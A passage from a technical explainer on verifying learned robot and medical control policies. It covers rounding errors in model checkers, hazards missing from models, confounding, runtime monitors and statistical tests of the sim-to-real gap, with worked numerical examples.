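|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.9999995 |
| 693,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 million | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 14.5 million | 0.49999975 | 0.50000025 |

When ordinary value iteration would have stopped and returned 0.25, the upper and lower values are still 0.5 apart, so the tool continues. Even if an engineer has to interrupt it, the upper value is still a valid upper bound on the failure probability.

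Before updating the upper values, the tool finds all states that cannot reach the unsafe state and sets them to 0. Otherwise, a state that loops forever without reaching the unsafe state would keep its initial value of 1, because each update would set it to its own current value. When computing a maximum in an MDP, the tool also merges groups of states in which the choices could keep the system circling forever. Both steps depend only on which transitions exist, so they involve no numerical error.

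Rounding can still make a computed bound wrong. Tools normally store numbers in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits, and round every result to the nearest number they can store. Even 0.1 can't be stored exactly. A lower bound rounded up may exceed the true probability, and an upper bound rounded down may fall below it.

Hartmanns tested this by checking whether the probability of reaching a target in a small chain is at most 0.5. The true probability is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, so the correct answer is no. PRISM and Storm both returned yes with their default settings. So did Storm with its "sound" setting and mcsta, the Modest toolset's model checker, with interval iteration. PRISM's interval iteration was right or wrong depending on the precision requested. PRISM and Storm both returned the correct answer when they used exact fractions, which is practical only for fairly small models.

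A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't matter for safety in practice, but the example shows a problem with yes-or-no answers. If the lower and upper values lie on opposite sides of the threshold, the tool should answer "unknown" or keep computing. Hartmanns found that none of the three tools appeared to check for this. An engineer can compare both values with the threshold by hand.

Modern processors can be set to round results down or up, which makes it possible to control the effect of rounding errors. Hartmanns's version of interval iteration rounds lower values down and upper values up, so rounding can widen the gap between them but cannot push either value past the true probability. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) adds a computer-checked proof that such code is correct and builds the code into mcsta. The proof covers the core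 calculation, but other parts of mcsta, including some steps that prepare the model, remain unverified.

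## Looking for states, outcomes and causes the model leaves out

A solver that controls its rounding errors gives a reliable result for the table of states and transitions it receives, but it cannot check whether that table is complete. If ice can make a delivery robot slide and the model has no icy state, Storm computes the risk as if the robot never encountered ice.

### Why intervals do not cover a missing state

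The ranges in an interval MDP cover errors in the probabilities of listed transitions but don't add missing transitions. Suppose the 10,000 observations per state that gave the toy model a worst-case failure probability of 0.149 all came from dry ground. Suppose also that in service, 5% of runs hit ice right after the start and end in harm, and that the model counts these runs as safe. The true failure probability is then 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19. More data from dry ground would only bring the computed bound closer to 0.14.

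A missing transition between two listed states causes the same problem. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible in the real system. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), calls this requirement graph preservation. Standard algorithms rely on it because they first work out which states can reach the target, and that set of states must be the same for every probability in the ranges. If the engineer wrongly sets a transition's probability to zero, it stays at zero even in the worst case.

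Data alone seldom justify giving an outcome zero probability. If an outcome never occurs in 20 trials, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its probability extends to 17%. Even a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, is about 14%. Zeros in the sepsis table that Choudhary and colleagues built can be based on little more than 20 trials.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a way to handle transitions that may or may not exist. It assumes a minimum probability for any transition that does exist, solves a separate model for each combination of existing transitions, and takes the worst result. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a single row with ten doubtful next states already has 1,023.

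Even this method covers only states in the model. To allow for others, an engineer can add a catch-all state, label it unsafe and give every row a small range of probability for reaching it. The hard part is justifying the upper end of that range.

### Hazards nobody listed, and faults that occur together

Gross's platelet model has no state for a failed delivery. If failed deliveries emptied the store in one run in a million, the true probability of a stockout under the best policy would be more than 3,000 times the computed 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰.

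A model can also include every fault but leave out a cause that several of them share. Suppose a car's camera misses an obstacle in 10% of images, and the car crashes after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if all the misses come from thick fog, which blinds the camera completely on one trip in ten, the probability is 0.1. The miss rate per image is 10% in both cases, so a correct interval around that rate would not reveal the difference, and the model needs to include fog in its state.

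### Doctors who know more than the record

Transition probabilities estimated from recorded decisions can be wrong in a way that more records do not fix. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of an illness. The doctors can tell which patients have it, but the records do not show it. A high dose helps everyone, and the doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

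| Probability of death | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 10% | 5% |
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| All cases, as the records show them | 14% | 36.5% |
| All cases, if everyone got this dose | 30% | 22.5% |

The high dose looks dangerous in the records because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. Statisticians call this *confounding*. A policy trained on the records would always give the low dose, and a model checker would return a 14% probability of death. The true probability would be 30%, higher than the 25% under the doctors' own choices. Ten times as many records would only narrow the interval around 14%.

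The remedies are to record what the doctors noticed or to assign doses at random, where that is ethical. If neither is possible, an analyst can assume hidden causes of various strengths to see how strong one must be to overturn the result. The sepsis model can have the same problem, because its 47 measurements cannot include everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

### History, reactions and change

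Brakes that have just made a hard stop are hot and work less well. A state that records only position and speed doesn't distinguish hot brakes from cold ones, just as a wide bin can group together different distances between a robot and a wall. An interval MDP can cover both conditions if its probability ranges include the values for hot and cold brakes, because its worst case lets a probability take a new value within its range on every visit to a state. Suilen and colleagues explain in their survey that letting the value change between visits often doesn't change the worst case.

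People may react to the policy. A hospital that hears the blood bank is running short might order extra units, which would empty the bank's stock sooner. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop might step into the road more often. Data collected before deployment cannot show these reactions, and Gross's platelet model draws demand from the same distribution whatever the bank does.

Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as wear, weather or new medical practice. Suppose an event had a probability of 0.1 during 1,000 old trials and has a probability of 0.3 in the 100 most recent ones. Pooling them gives an estimate of about 0.12 and a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14, which excludes the current value of 0.3. Suilen and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. Clopper–Pearson intervals rely on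 the same assumption.

### Adding a term for departures from the model

Engineers can sometimes bound the combined effect of a model's omissions, even though they can't be sure of having listed them all. A *departure* is any event that breaks one of the model's assumptions, such as meeting ice or missing a delivery. Assume the model is right until the first departure. Let p be the model's probability of harm within T steps, and d the probability of a departure within T steps.

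1. Pair each real run with a model run, as in the coupling argument, so that both make the same moves until the real run departs.
2. If the real run ends in harm without a departure, the paired model run ends in harm too. The probability of this is at most p.
3. If the real run departs, assume the worst and count it as harmful. The probability of this is d.

Adding the two cases gives

real risk within T steps ≤ p + d.

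The argument also works if p is an upper bound, for instance from an interval MDP or a conservative abstraction. Engineers can estimate d by observing complete runs and counting departures. If n independent runs contain none, the 95% upper limit on d is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a departure | Upper limit on d | Bound if p = 0.14 | Bound if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.1499 | 0.0100 |
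| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1410 | 0.0011 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1401 | 0.0002 |

With 300 runs, the toy policy barely stays within its limit of 0.15. For a policy with a computed risk of one in 10,000, 300 runs give a bound of 1%, nearly all of it from d. More observed runs would lower that bound, but a more precise model would hardly change it. For the best platelet policy, d would fall to the computed stockout risk only after nearly ten billion 100-day runs.

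Safety arguments in general use a similar sum. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) defines doubt as 1 minus confidence and treats the doubt in a claim as no greater than the sum of the doubts in its supporting claims. It describes this rule as sound but often highly conservative. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, adding any uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence. An engineer who lists ten assumptions, each with a doubt of 1%, arrives at a total doubt of 10%, while one who relies on the same assumptions without listing them appears to have none.

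The bound on d is only as reliable as the count of departures. In the dosing example, every patient moves between listed states, so reviewers could check 3,000 patients without noticing a departure, even though the true risk is twice the computed one. The bound roughly doubles if reviewers notice only half of all departures, and the count gives no bound if they notice none.

The observed runs also have to resemble the deployment, with the same policy, the same length and the same mix of conditions. Suppose engineers make 300 runs over ten days in a place that has fog one day in 50. They have an 82% chance of seeing no fog. Runs on the same day have the same weather, so the 300 runs do not count as independent trials.

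### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Tests before deployment cannot cover what changes afterwards, so engineers also compare the model with reality while the system runs. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), such monitoring scales to much larger systems than verification before deployment but gives weaker guarantees.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), start from a proof instead of a probability. Their model lists the actions a controller may take and gives the equations of motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks a proof that no permitted sequence of actions can lead to a crash. A method called ModelPlex then turns the model into two tests the system can run at every step.

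- The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof permits an action in the current state.
- The *model monitor* tests whether the last observed movement fits the equations. For example, a car that accelerates at rate A for time t must gain exactly At in speed.

The learning program may choose only among the permitted actions if the last movement fits the equations. Otherwise, the proof no longer identifies the safe actions, so the program may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe as long as its surroundings behave as the model describes.

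They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states.

| Starting states that led to a crash | With monitors | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model accurate | 0 | 10,492 |
| Random position errors | 5 | 10,561 |

In the second row, the simulator shifted the car's relative position by two units with 5% probability. The theorem does not cover this case, so the low number of crashes is an experimental result for one small disturbance. At 50% probability, crashes rose to 41, or 34 for a version that tried to steer back to states the model describes. Avoiding crashes also did not make the policy useful, because even with an accurate model the monitored car lost track of the leader from 12,375 of the starting states.

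### Keeping several candidate models

The 2018 method has only one model, so it has no alternative when that model fails. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) therefore starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof. At every step, the program discards the models that the last observation contradicts, then picks an action that all the remaining models permit. One version prefers actions that help rule out more models. The car becomes less cautious as fewer models remain.

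In one example, a pedestrian near a crosswalk may keep walking along the pavement or turn into the road. The car has to allow for both until the pedestrian's movement rules one out. In another example, an unknown factor changes how strongly a car responds to its controls. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method.

The safety theorem requires that one of the candidate models is accurate and that every state has at least one action that all the remaining candidates permit. A pedestrian who stops halfway across and turns back might fit neither model. If observations contradict every candidate, the algorithm as printed allows any action, because no candidates remain to restrict the choice.

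### Detecting a change in probabilities

These monitors can reject a model after one observation because its equations allow only certain movements. A probabilistic model is harder to refute because it is compatible with any outcome to which it assigns a nonzero probability, so evidence of a mismatch has to build up. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) collect that evidence by betting against the model, as a gambler would.

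1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Before each step, assign a factor to every possible next state. The average factor must be at most 1 under all the probabilities that the interval model allows.
3. After the step, multiply the score by the factor for the state that occurred.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 20, or immediately if the model rules out what happened.

If the model is right, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

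In their example, an agent moves along a line, and the model gives each intended move a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. When the agent tries to move right, a monitor can multiply its score by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip, because the average factor under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. An unmodelled wind raises the true probability of success to 0.95. If the agent keeps moving right, the score reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

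Usually nobody knows about the wind in advance, so the monitor has to learn which factors work. The delay depends heavily on the information the monitor uses. In a test where the agent tried to move left 90% of the time, the average delays were roughly as follows.

| How the monitor sets its factors | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | 130 |
| Learns from the agent's position | 350 |
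| Learns from how likely the model rated each outcome | 1,200 |
| Learns each transition separately | 2,100 |

The monitor that uses only the model's ratings cannot detect the wind if the agent moves left and right equally often. Slips occur in 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left, so the average is 25%, the same as the model's central estimate.

Kurečka and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, on 210,221 simulated runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. Their own general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these mismatches, the monitor based on the model's ratings missed 15.8%, and the one that learns each transition separately missed 21.5%. The absence of an alarm is therefore only moderate evidence that the model still fits.

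Harm can occur before a monitor detects the problem. In the dosing example, a monitor could eventually detect it because 30% of patients would die instead of 14%. But even a monitor given the true death rate in advance would need data from about 35 patients, about 11 of whom would die.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean agreement between a model and the system it describes. Its monitor gives an interval for how well the model has predicted the system so far, rather than an alarm. Engineers can give extra weight to the transitions that matter most, such as an escape from a region that the model treats as permanently safe. Without further assumptions, a good record supports few conclusions about the future.

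### Updating the model and checking it again

After detecting a change, engineers can update the model and repeat the check while the system is in use. In the 2022 method by Suilen and colleagues, a probability range can widen again when new data conflict with it, and the model checker then computes a new worst case and a new policy. The method suits changing conditions better than Hoeffding intervals do, but it still needs a correct list of possible transitions.

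In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the transition probabilities while a policy is learning, then use PRISM with the new estimates to recompute which actions a safety filter allows. They assume that the environment does not change and that the engineer knows the possible transitions, so their method corrects poor estimates but does not find hazards missing from the model.

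Repeating a full check can take too long for a moving vehicle. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid this by proving safety in advance for a family of models. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. As measurements during the journey narrow the bounds on these constants, the filter allows the train to brake later. If the brakes faded on a long descent, θ would no longer be constant, and the bounds from earlier measurements could be too optimistic.

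### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe response still exists. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each assumption behind a proof still holds and combine these estimates into one. They write that when the combined estimate is low, the system could switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a human for help.

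The alarm, the switch to a fail-safe and the fail-safe's response all take time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If the alarm and the switch to emergency braking take half a second, it needs 35 metres, so an alarm 30 metres from an obstacle comes too late. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) allows for such delays by checking a short way ahead, so that the fail-safe starts before the system leaves the region where its safety proof applies. Any such prediction depends on a model of the system's motion, so it could also be wrong, for example on unexpected ice.

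Stopping is also not always safe. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) ends a run when it raises an alarm, and engineers can revise the policy before the next run. That works for a warehouse robot that can stand still, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a sepsis patient still needs treatment. In Brorholt and colleagues' method, if no action is safe enough, the filter allows the actions closest to the safest one available, and these may still be very dangerous.

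A backup controller can fail for the same reason as the main one. If engineers proved both controllers safe using a model that assumes dry roads, neither proof applies on ice.

A fallback that works makes the departure term smaller. If 1% of runs depart from the model and the fallback prevents harm in nine out of ten of them, departures add 0.1 percentage points to the risk instead of 1. False alarms add some risk back, because the fallback can itself cause harm. If they occur in 5% of runs and the fallback causes harm in one out of 100 of those, they add 0.05 percentage points.

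The figure of nine out of ten also needs evidence, but real departures are rare. Engineers can stage them, but if ten staged departures all end safely, this shows with 95% confidence only that the fallback fails in at most 26% of such cases. They also can't stage hazards that nobody has thought of.

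## Testing the environment model against data from the real system

Engineers can learn many things only from the real system, including how often a fallback works. Roboticists call the difference between a model's behaviour and the real system's the *sim-to-real gap*. A conformance test measures this gap and compares it with a limit.

### Planning the test

1. Write down the conditions in which the system will operate, such as lighting, road surface, load, sensor quality and the longest acceptable delay between a measurement and an action.
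2. Freeze the policy, the model and the limit on the gap. Then collect new data in those conditions, with the policy in control.
3. Add tests in the states where an error would change the result most.
4. Compare single transitions with the model's probabilities.
5. Compare whole runs with simulated ones.
6. Build the measured mismatch into the model and run the model checker again.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the operating conditions for every learned component and the properties its output should have. A test on dry floors gives little evidence about wet ones, so the recorded conditions also limit where the evidence applies.

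The test data must be new because an optimized policy exploits errors in the data behind the model. The policy should be in control while the data are collected, because the mix of situations inside a bin and the effect of hidden causes both depend on which policy chooses the actions. This is hard in a hospital, where nobody should let an untested network set doses. The network can instead recommend doses alongside the doctors without setting them. That would show which doses it recommends and how far real patients lie from the cluster centres used in the verification, but not what the recommended doses would do.

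Ordinary runs cover the common states, but engineers have to create the rare, dangerous ones, for example by placing a robot close to a wall. Peper and colleagues did the equivalent in simulation when they built their waypoint model, placing the agent in each of 576 tiles and recording 200 position estimates per tile. On real hardware, staged tests can miss effects that build up during a run, because a robot that starts in the chosen state may have cold brakes and a full battery.

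Sensors need testing across many states too. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, note that camera images may blur at high speed and that laser beams may reflect badly at particular angles. They therefore divide the states into regions and use conformal prediction to compute a separate error bound for each. Given 99 measured errors, the 95th smallest is an upper bound on the next error with probability at least 95%. This holds only if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in weather between testing and deployment can break this condition.

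### Deciding what counts as agreement

Suppose engineers watch the toy policy reach the middle state 100 times, and 30 of these visits end in harm. The model's probability of harm from that state is 0.2, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.21 to 0.40. If the rest of the table is right, the corresponding interval for the failure probability is 0.149 to 0.28, so the policy very probably violates its limit of 0.15.

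If 20 of the 100 visits had ended in harm, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.29. It contains the model's value of 0.2, but also 0.25, at which the policy would fail with probability 0.175. A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of agreement, and a test on very little data is likely to find none even if the model is wrong.

It is better to set a tolerance first and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. The toy policy meets its limit if harm follows the middle state at most 21.4% of the time. If the true figure is 20%, engineers need nearly 5,000 visits to that state for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the limit is met. They would need far fewer for a policy with a wider safety margin.

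When engineers test many rows of the table, some will disagree with the data by chance, so the union-bound correction applies here too. If they revise the model after a failed test, the data from that test become part of its training data, and they need new data to test the revised model.

### Comparing whole runs

A model can match the overall failure rate even if it leaves out some of the history that affects the next step. The sepsis model, for example, nearly reproduced the real survival rate, but its simulated stays were too short. Engineers should therefore also compare how long runs last, how much time they spend near danger and how they end.

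Shin, Shin and Bae (2022), in *Environment Imitation*, tested a learned environment model against data from a small LEGO car that followed the border between a white and a black area. A simple controller steered the car left or right by a fixed angle, depending on the brightness under its sensor. The researchers recorded the car on its real track and trained a neural network to predict the next sensor reading from the last ten readings and steering angles. They then ran the controller 100 times with the network in place of the track and compared the results with 100 new runs on the real track. They used eight measures of driving, such as how often and how far the car strayed.

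The best training method scored 98.7% agreement after three one-second recordings and 99.3% after 30. A model that changed the sensor reading at random scored 82%, which makes these figures less impressive. The network also scored at least 96% with two steering angles absent from its training data, a harder test than reproducing behaviour it was trained on.

Each test run lasted only a second, however, and the network received the first ten of about 25 readings from the real run, so it had to predict little more than half a second. Shin and colleagues report that errors did not build up noticeably in runs ten times as long. Their score measures typical driving, so a network could do well on it and still miss the one run in 1,000 in which the car leaves the track.

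Real runs are expensive, and robotics studies often have few of them. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), two policies for handling an energy bar succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The 95% intervals for their success rates are wide, from 41% to 85% and from 46% to 88%. But even 20 trials can show how a policy fails. In six of its seven failures, the first policy either failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. An engineer can check whether the environment model includes such events, which takes far fewer runs than estimating how likely they are.

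### Adding the measured gap to the model

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between simulation and reality on real robots, then verified their controllers with that gap included. They used small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely, and a four-legged walking robot. They modelled each robot as a point that moves forwards or backwards and turns.

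1. Send the robot to a random place and give it a random command.
2. After one model step, measure how far the robot's position and heading are from the model's prediction.
3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest difference, Λ.
4. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the model.
5. Test the controller in this modified model on randomly generated obstacle courses.

If the N measurements are independent, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the next difference will be at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. At 95% confidence, this probability was at least 99.5% for the wheeled robots, from 600 measurements, and at least 97% for the walking robot, from 100 measurements.

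The researchers tried various controllers until they had one for each type of robot that succeeded in the modified model with probability at least 99%, again at 95% confidence. They then ran the wheeled robots on 40 random courses and the walking robot on ten, and all 50 runs succeeded. This is encouraging, but at the same confidence level, these runs alone show only that the failure rate is below 7.2% for the wheeled robots and below 26% for the walking robot.

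The theorem about Λ covers a single step, while a simulated course could last 200 steps. If the error at each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, the union bound on the chance that this happens at least once in 200 steps is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Reducing that bound to 1% would take about 60,000 measurements instead of 600. The guarantee also holds only for random commands in random places, and a controller's commands near obstacles may produce larger errors.

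Modeling disturbances as random can also understate their combined effect. Pushes in random directions mostly cancel, so after 100 steps their combined effect is typically ten times that of a single push. A slope that pushes the robot the same way at every step has 100 times the effect of a single push. A model checker can cover this possibility by assigning no probabilities to the disturbances and computing the result for the worst sequence of them.

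A second study by the same group shows how much the gap between simulator and robot can depend on the test site. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, scored how closely a walking robot followed a commanded speed, counting any score above zero as a pass. The worst score in the simulator was 0.014, a narrow pass. They then searched for the speed at which the simulator and the robot differed most, using earlier results to choose each new test. The largest difference they found was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp.

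Subtracting the laboratory gap from the simulator's score gives −0.091, so passing in simulation no longer guaranteed passing in reality. The robot did fail, with a worst score of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think the likely cause was the battery, which lost voltage as it ran down. On grass, sand and the ramp, the robot failed because it slipped.

If the model is accurate in most states and poor in a few, a single figure for the gap is larger than necessary in most states. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the figure vary with the state and the action. It also accounts for randomness, which an earlier version of the method ignored. In the paper's test, a controller from that earlier work hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

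Their new function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the *average* outcome. Single outcomes can vary widely even when the predicted average is correct, so a safety check must also limit that variation. Their proof also applies its statistical bound to one state and action at a time, but the conclusion requires the bound to hold at all the sampled points at once. A union-bound correction would fix this but make the allowance larger.

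Those 1,000 runs took place in Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator. The 2026 paper, like *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), measures the distance from a simple model to a detailed simulator and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. The distance from the simulator to the real robot still needs to be measured separately.

In a model with finitely many states, engineers can account for the mismatch by widening the probability ranges until they contain the intervals from the new data. In the toy example, the range for harm after the middle state would have to extend to 0.40, which would raise the worst-case failure probability to at least 0.28.

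### A probability that the model still fits

Peper and colleagues leave the model unchanged and estimate how likely it is to cover a new environment. They make this estimate after the worst-case check, using a Bayesian step that updates an initial belief with data.

1. Run the system in the new environment and sort the recorded states into the model's tiles.
2. In each tile, count how often each size of estimation error occurred.
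3. Add 1 to every count. The results define a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of true probabilities is.
4. Draw many sets of probabilities from this distribution and calculate the fraction that lie inside the model's intervals.
5. Use the median of these fractions over all tiles as the score.

In the waypoint task, the researchers created new environments by adding a constant error to the agent's estimates of the waypoint's position, and collected 1,000 runs from each.

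| Size of the added error | Runs that succeeded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

All ten environments with an added error scored 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly from the unchanged ones. But the comparison excludes errors between 0 and 2.45. The researchers counted an environment as different only if its measured success rate was clearly outside the model-checked range of 0.58 to 1, and the results for the smaller errors were inconclusive. An engineer could notice that half the runs now fail without a statistical test. The test would be most useful for detecting a small drop in success, such as from 100% to 95%, but nobody knows how well it would do that.

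The score also overstates the probability that the safety theorem requires. The theorem applies if the new environment lies inside the model's intervals in every tile, but the median doesn't depend on how badly the worst half of the tiles fit. The posterior distributions of different tiles are independent, so the probability that all tiles fit is the product of their fractions. With only 20 tiles and a median of 0.78, this product is at most 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few data points lower the minimum, but even the minimum would be too high.

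A modeller can also raise the score by widening the model's intervals so that they contain more of the posterior distribution, but wider intervals lower the guaranteed probability of success.

All these results, and those for the car that must climb a hill, come from simulations. The researchers plan to apply the method to racing drones and to the landing of fixed-wing aircraft.

Suppose an analyst does obtain a valid posterior probability of 95% that the model covers the real system. If it does, the failure probability is at most the computed bound, β. If it doesn't, the model provides no limit, so the failure probability could be as high as 1. For the next run, this gives

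failure probability ≤ 0.95 × β + 0.05 × 1.

| Computed bound β | Overall bound with 5% doubt | Overall bound with 0.1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0595 | 0.0110 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0501 | 0.0011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0500 | 0.0010 |

If the doubt about the model is 5%, the overall bound cannot fall below about 5%, however small the computed risk becomes, so further effort should go into testing the model.

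The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every run fails if the model is wrong. If separate evidence shows that the failure probability is at most 2% even when the model is wrong, the second term shrinks from 0.05 to 0.001. That evidence could come from direct tests or from a physical safeguard, such as a speed limiter, that doesn't depend on the model.

### The cost of testing without a model

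Engineers can estimate the failure rate without relying on the model by counting failures in real runs. As with departures, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

If the plan allows one failure, supporting the second claim takes about 4,700 runs. A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

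In the platelet study, one run lasts 100 days, so a single blood bank would need about 820 years to complete 3,000 runs. Retraining the policy would restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates in a practical amount of time.

A model reduces the number of trials needed because engineers can test its parts separately. Suppose a delivery robot hits a person only if its camera and backup sensor both fail to detect the person. If each fails at most once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in a million. Showing that each sensor meets its 1-in-1,000 limit, with an overall confidence of 95%, takes about 3,700 trials of each without a failure, or 7,400 in total, instead of 3 million runs of the whole robot.

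The saving depends on the assumption that the backup fails no more often after a camera miss than at other times. If low sunlight blinds both sensors, the backup might fail in one in ten cases where the camera has missed someone. The robot would then hit a person up to once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times the calculated limit.

Engineers can drop the assumption by testing the backup only when the camera has missed someone. But if the camera misses one person in 1,000, collecting 3,700 misses takes 3.7 million trials, so this approach no longer reduces the amount of testing. Engineers could cause misses deliberately, for instance by shining a lamp at the camera, but then they have to assume that these misses resemble those in service.

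As in the fog example, the model's state has to include the shared cause, here the position of the sun. Zheng and colleagues warn that information can be lost where one component passes its output to another, and that good results for one component do not show that the whole system works. Some tests of complete runs are therefore still needed. A few hundred such tests cannot confirm a risk of one in a million, but they can expose a strong link between parts that the model treats as separate.

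### Comparisons with real failure rates

The most direct evidence for a model-checked probability would be a matching failure rate for the same policy on the real system. No comparison of this kind appears to have been published for a learned policy.

Several studies come close to testing a model against data from the real system. Cleaveland and colleagues compared their computed ranges with 500 runs of an automatic braking system, and Delgrange and colleagues compared their models' values with observed runs, but both did so in simulation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a real trial in which underwater vehicles collected data from sensor networks, using policies from a planner based on probabilistic model checking. These policies outperformed ones designed by hand, which shows that the model was good enough to find better policies but doesn't show that its probabilities were right. *Probabilistic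 Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites an early project on a learned policy, the 2013 work of Pathak and colleagues on how the humanoid robot iCub can safely reach for objects near obstacles.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, put verified neural networks on real hardware. Their method trains a policy for a small region of starting states, verifies it by statistical model checking, and then enlarges the region for as long as the policy can be trained to pass again. A policy passes if verification establishes with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs break a safety limit or fall short of a minimum level of performance. Verification requires at least 459 simulated runs without a violation.

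The researchers tested the final policies on a cart that balances a pole and on a small four-rotor drone, with and without wind from a powerful fan. A policy trained with added noise flew the drone most smoothly and with the smallest average tracking error. A linear controller whose safety proof relied on a simplified model of the drone failed to complete the drone task in the wind.

These results support the training method, but they are mainly tracking errors and completion times from a small number of runs, so they give no real failure rate to compare with the simulated limit of 1%. Showing the same limit on the real drone would take at least 459 flights without a violation. The researchers also did not fly policies that had failed verification, so the experiment cannot show whether verification distinguishes policies that are safe on the real drone from those that aren't.

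In a further test, the researchers flew two drone policies in Gazebo, a different simulator from the one used for verification. Both policies had passed verification for the first, smallest region, but neither completed the course. The course may have taken them outside that region, or the two simulators may differ too much. An engineer could find out by recording whether each flight left the region before it went wrong.

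A proper comparison for a learned policy may take only a few hundred runs if the policy fails fairly often. Researchers could choose a policy with a computed failure probability of 0.14, publish the prediction and then run the policy 500 times on the real system. If it failed in 70 runs, the 95% interval for its real failure probability would be about 0.11 to 0.17. This would be a fair test of the model's common transitions, though it would reveal little about rare hazards.

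### What credibility standards require

Engineers in medicine and spaceflight have long had to decide how far to trust a simulation. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, its standard for simulations of medical devices. The standard requires engineers to state the question they want to answer and the *context of use*, which is the role the model plays in answering it. They then assess the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A higher risk requires stronger evidence that the model can be trusted.

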